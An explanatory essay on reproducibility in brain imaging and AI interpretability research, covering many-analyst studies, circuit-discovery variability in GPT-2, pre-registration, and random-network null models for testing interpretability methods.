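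Teams whose maps were smoother, meaning that neighbouring voxels had more similar values, were more likely to answer yes. The choice of software and the correction for multiple tests also seemed to matter, though the evidence was less consistent. On two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern to most of the others, and four of those teams had failed to separate the brain's response to the size of a gain from its response to the task in general. Applying the same threshold and region boundaries to every team's map left about as much disagreement as before.

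The teams' maps agreed more than their yes-or-no answers did. Within the largest group of similar maps, the average correlation between teams ranged from 0.44 to 0.85, depending on the hypothesis. *Go Figure*, a paper on how to present brain images, criticizes people who cite the study for usually leaving out the agreement between maps. A yes-or-no answer can turn a small difference near a threshold into a complete disagreement. Groups also agreed more in a later study of brain measurements made with light, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, where at least 80 per cent of them agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the whole sample.

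Researchers overestimated how many teams would find support for the hypotheses. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran markets in which researchers bet on the share of teams that would answer yes to each one. Averaged over the hypotheses, the prediction was 60 per cent in the market for people who had analysed the data and 69 per cent in the market for other researchers, while the true share was under a third.

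### Thousands of analyses of one circuit

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured the same kind of variation in circuit discovery. The study used GPT-2 small and the standard task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Mahale varied seven choices:

- the objective used to find the circuit
- the method of replacing missing signals
- the altered prompts that supply the replacements
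- the score used to grade the circuit
- the size cut-off
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from published work. Every run with one of the seven discovery objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit passed the cut-off in 8,279 of these, and the remaining 7,561 produced a result.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The statement gave the circuit's size class and whether it lay mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers. Mahale then calculated the flip rate, the chance that two analyses picked at random give different statements:

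F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that produced statement c. The flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement was a large circuit mainly in the early layers (41 per cent of analyses), followed by a small circuit mainly in the late layers (28 per cent). The grading score was the most influential of the seven choices, but fixing it lowered the flip rate only to 59.4 per cent. Fixing the sample of prompts hardly changed the rate.

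Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27 per cent for discovered circuits and 42 per cent for random ones, so the discovered circuits contain some information. Both averages include circuits of 5,000 connections or more, which always led to the same statement, even when drawn at random. Without these, Mahale's figures imply flip rates of about 45 per cent for discovered circuits and 70 per cent for random ones.

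The circuits also behaved differently. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of prompts, about the rate expected by chance given their accuracies. Bayat Makou and colleagues had found that different-looking circuits carried out the same computation, but they used one discovery method and varied the data, whereas Mahale varied the method. Mahale's results cover one small model and one task, and a planned replication on a second model had not yet been run.

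### Registering a plan

To pre-register a study, researchers publish a dated record of their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, so that negative results are published too. Interest in both grew after a series of failed replications. In the best-known project, researchers repeated 100 psychology experiments. *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results* reports that 97 per cent of the original studies had a positive result, but only 36 per cent of the replications did.

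Registered studies report fewer positive results. In 2015, Kaplan and Irvin looked at large US government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for treating or preventing cardiovascular disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found that 96 per cent of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of registered reports. Both differences would be expected if registration prevents false positives. But trials changed in other ways around 2000, and psychologists may choose registered reports for claims they already doubt, so registration probably doesn't fully explain either difference.

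Registration would not have made the 70 teams agree, because each could have registered a different plan and followed it. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues accept this, and recommend that researchers analyse complex data in several ways and report all the results. Researchers can register those analyses in advance.

Researchers can still run unplanned analyses after fixing a plan. The plan only lets readers distinguish these analyses from the planned test. This should ease some researchers' worry that a fixed plan discourages exploration, which is how most interpretability findings begin. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work from the statistical tests it recommends, because such work is meant to generate hypotheses.

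Plans can also be flawed, as Mahale's pre-registered study shows. The registered comparison pooled random circuits of every size, which made the discovered circuits look less stable than random ones (a flip rate of 73 per cent against 68). Holding size constant reversed the result. Mahale reported both comparisons and explained why the registered one misleads. A dated log recorded every change to the plan and whether it was made before or after seeing the affected result. Mahale had also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

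The objection that fixing an analysis in advance takes too long is weaker in machine learning than in medicine. Mahale fixed the decision thresholds on 6 August 2026 and dated the finished paper 12 August. But when experiments are this quick, a dishonest researcher can run one privately and register the analysis plan afterwards. Using test data that another group releases only after the registration would make this harder.

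Machine learning researchers have tried pre-registration on a small scale. The NeurIPS conference hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 where reviewers judged proposals before the researchers ran the experiments. The format has not become a normal way to publish in the field.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a different reform in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticism at any time, and gradually turn what works into shared guidelines. They deliberately don't set specific guidelines, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.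 Their examples of good practice include reporting negative cases and running each method on random models. Criticism after publication can expose an arbitrary choice of grading method, but a registration would show whether the researchers made that choice before seeing the scores.

### An example registration

The following invented plan is for a study that trains image classifiers with saliency guided training, using the plain gradient as the shaping method.

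| Item | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the training make plain-gradient maps describe the classifier more accurately? |
| Networks | 20 with saliency guided training, 20 with the sham, 20 with ordinary training |
| Sham control | The same loss, but masking an equal number of pixels chosen at random |
| Settings | Chosen by accuracy on validation images, before anyone makes a saliency map |
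| Primary score | On 500 new photographs, the rank correlation between the saliency on each object and the change in the classifier's output when an editor replaces that object with another |
| Secondary scores | Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, reported as overlapping with the training |
| Check on the grader | A classifier's own maps must score higher than maps taken from each of 20 untrained networks; otherwise the study makes no claim about faithfulness |
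| Claim of improvement | Saliency guided training beats the sham by at least 0.05, and the 95 per cent interval excludes zero |
| Stopping rule | Nobody calculates the primary score until all 60 networks are finished, and nobody adds networks afterwards |
| Changes | A dated log, recording what the researchers had seen at the time |

If the primary score varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.05, groups of 20 networks give a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.03 for the difference between two groups, which is narrow enough to detect an improvement of 0.05. Comparison with the ordinary networks tests whether training on masked images helps at all, and comparison with the sham group tests whether the benefit depends on using the saliency map to choose the pixels.

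The stopping rule matters because scores fluctuate. If researchers checked after every few networks and stopped at the first significant difference, they would find one too often even when the training had no effect.

The plan would be much weaker if its primary score were sufficiency under SmoothGrad. The researchers could follow it exactly and still report an artefact shared by SmoothGrad and the shaping method as an improvement. Registration prevents them from choosing a favourable grader after seeing the scores, but it doesn't correct errors that the registered grader shares with the shaping method.

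### The dead salmon and random networks

This plan tests the grader on a null model, a system known to lack the property being measured. The most famous null model in brain imaging was a dead salmon. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put it in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity was significantly related to the task. The researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so noise alone was enough to make some of them significant.

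Interpretability researchers can use a network with random weights in place of the salmon, because it has learned nothing from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which interpretability methods produced convincing explanations of such networks. Some saliency maps still looked plausible after researchers randomized the network's weights. Probes read linguistic information from random networks with high accuracy, and circuit methods found several incompatible circuits in small random ones.

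A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations after passing them through a much wider layer, in which only a few units are active at a time. Researchers hope that each of these units, called latents, will respond to one concept. An autoencoder often has tens of thousands of latents, so researchers have a language model describe each one from passages that activate it. They then test whether a language model can use the description to recognize where the latent was active.

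*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. In the larger models, descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals. Scores fell close to chance in a control that replaced each word with new random noise every time it appeared.

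These scores can be accurate, because even a random network processes the same word in a similar way each time. A latent can therefore respond to "dog", and "responds to the word dog" is then a correct description, but it doesn't show that the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. The standard score doesn't measure this difference, so training a model to raise it might only produce more latents that respond to single words.

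Random and trained networks are easier to distinguish in some settings. The descriptions scored noticeably worse for random copies of the smallest Pythia models than for the trained originals. Earlier studies found clear differences in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess.

### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then repeats the whole procedure on B random networks of the same design, training a new probe for each, and calculates

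p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, none of which scores as high as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tried this with three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks each time. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already present in the words themselves and survives random processing.

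The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random versions of Pythia-160M kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the input. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. Comparing those layers with guessing would have made them appear to add information that the embeddings already contained.

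Testing an analysis on an untrained network takes little compute because it requires no retraining. A researcher can also randomize a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model, and each of these tests something different.

When the score measures faithfulness, a high score for an untrained network is not necessarily an error, because an explanation can accurately describe what that network computes. The example plan therefore grades maps from untrained networks against the trained classifier, which those maps can't describe.

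### When several explanations fit

Random networks reveal only some of the ways in which an explanation can fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four:

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A circuit changes when the researcher samples new prompts | More data, intervals, correction for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | No explanation of the permitted kind fits the network well | Reporting the remaining error, trying another kind |
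| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible circuits fit equally well | Interventions that distinguish them |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | A probe can read a concept, and the researcher says the model uses it | Null models, or testing the claim directly |

The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem, because better statistics don't solve it. Its example is a tiny network with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher tests possible circuits by setting every unit outside the circuit to zero. The circuits containing only A, only B, and both units all reproduce the output perfectly. More data wouldn't help the researcher choose between them, because none ever makes an error. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

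An intervention can distinguish the candidate circuits. If the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The B-only circuit predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Forcing B to 1 rules out the A-only circuit in the same way, so only the circuit with both units is consistent with both results. This works because the researcher knew which units to change. In a large network, finding interventions that distinguish the candidates is still an open problem.

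Lee and colleagues give a more realistic example. Suppose that a neuron in a translation model makes the Spanish word for "doctor" masculine, and that every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Those data can't show which it responds to, but testing it on a sentence about a man who is not a doctor could.

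### Choosing a harder null model

A null model can also be too easy to beat. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, argues that this has misled much of the research on the brain as a network of connected regions. Many studies announce a new feature of brain networks after showing that random networks lack it, although the feature follows from something already known. For example, brain regions were already known to form clusters, and a clustered network of this kind is also a "small world", with many tight groups of regions and short paths between them. Researchers have still reported the small world as a new feature, which a comparison with random networks that have no clusters will nearly always seem to show.

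Rubinov calls this circular because the test almost guarantees the result. This error differs from selecting and testing on the same data, and it persists in replications because new brains also have clusters.

The proposed remedy is a benchmark model that reproduces everything important researchers already know and is otherwise random. In an invented example, a feature scored 3.02 in a brain-like network. Random networks without the known clusters typically scored 2.72, which made the feature look significant (p < 0.01). Random networks with the clusters scored 3.00, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.36).

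To estimate how common the error is, Rubinov searched ten journals for articles published from 2014 to 2018 and read the 235 that matched. About 61 per cent used a suitable network model, and 56 per cent of those contained at least one circular analysis. Applying these rates to the 11,395 articles that a wider search found for 2013 to 2022 gives about 3,900, which Rubinov reports as more than three thousand. The estimate is rough because the ten journals may not represent the rest and the count depends on one person's judgement of what was already known. A circular analysis may also have had little effect on a paper's main conclusion.

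Rubinov defends benchmark models against the possible objection that they make discoveries harder, arguing that a harder test prevents false discoveries. Critics could also object that nobody agrees on what a benchmark for something as broad as cognition should contain, but Rubinov replies that researchers can start with narrower questions. Interpretability researchers also have trouble deciding what a benchmark should contain, but the trained embeddings were an obvious thing to include in the probing experiment on place names.

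For a study that trains on explanations, a random network is usually too easy a comparison. It can show that a grading score responds to things other than learning. But because it never went through the shaping step, it can't show how that step changes the score. A grader might separate ordinary networks from random ones perfectly and still give higher scores because of a side effect of training on explanations. Kriegeskorte and colleagues similarly warned in 2009 that an analysis can pass a test on pure noise and still be circular. The closest benchmark is a network given the same training with a sham signal, like the one that revealed the side effects of HINT's training.
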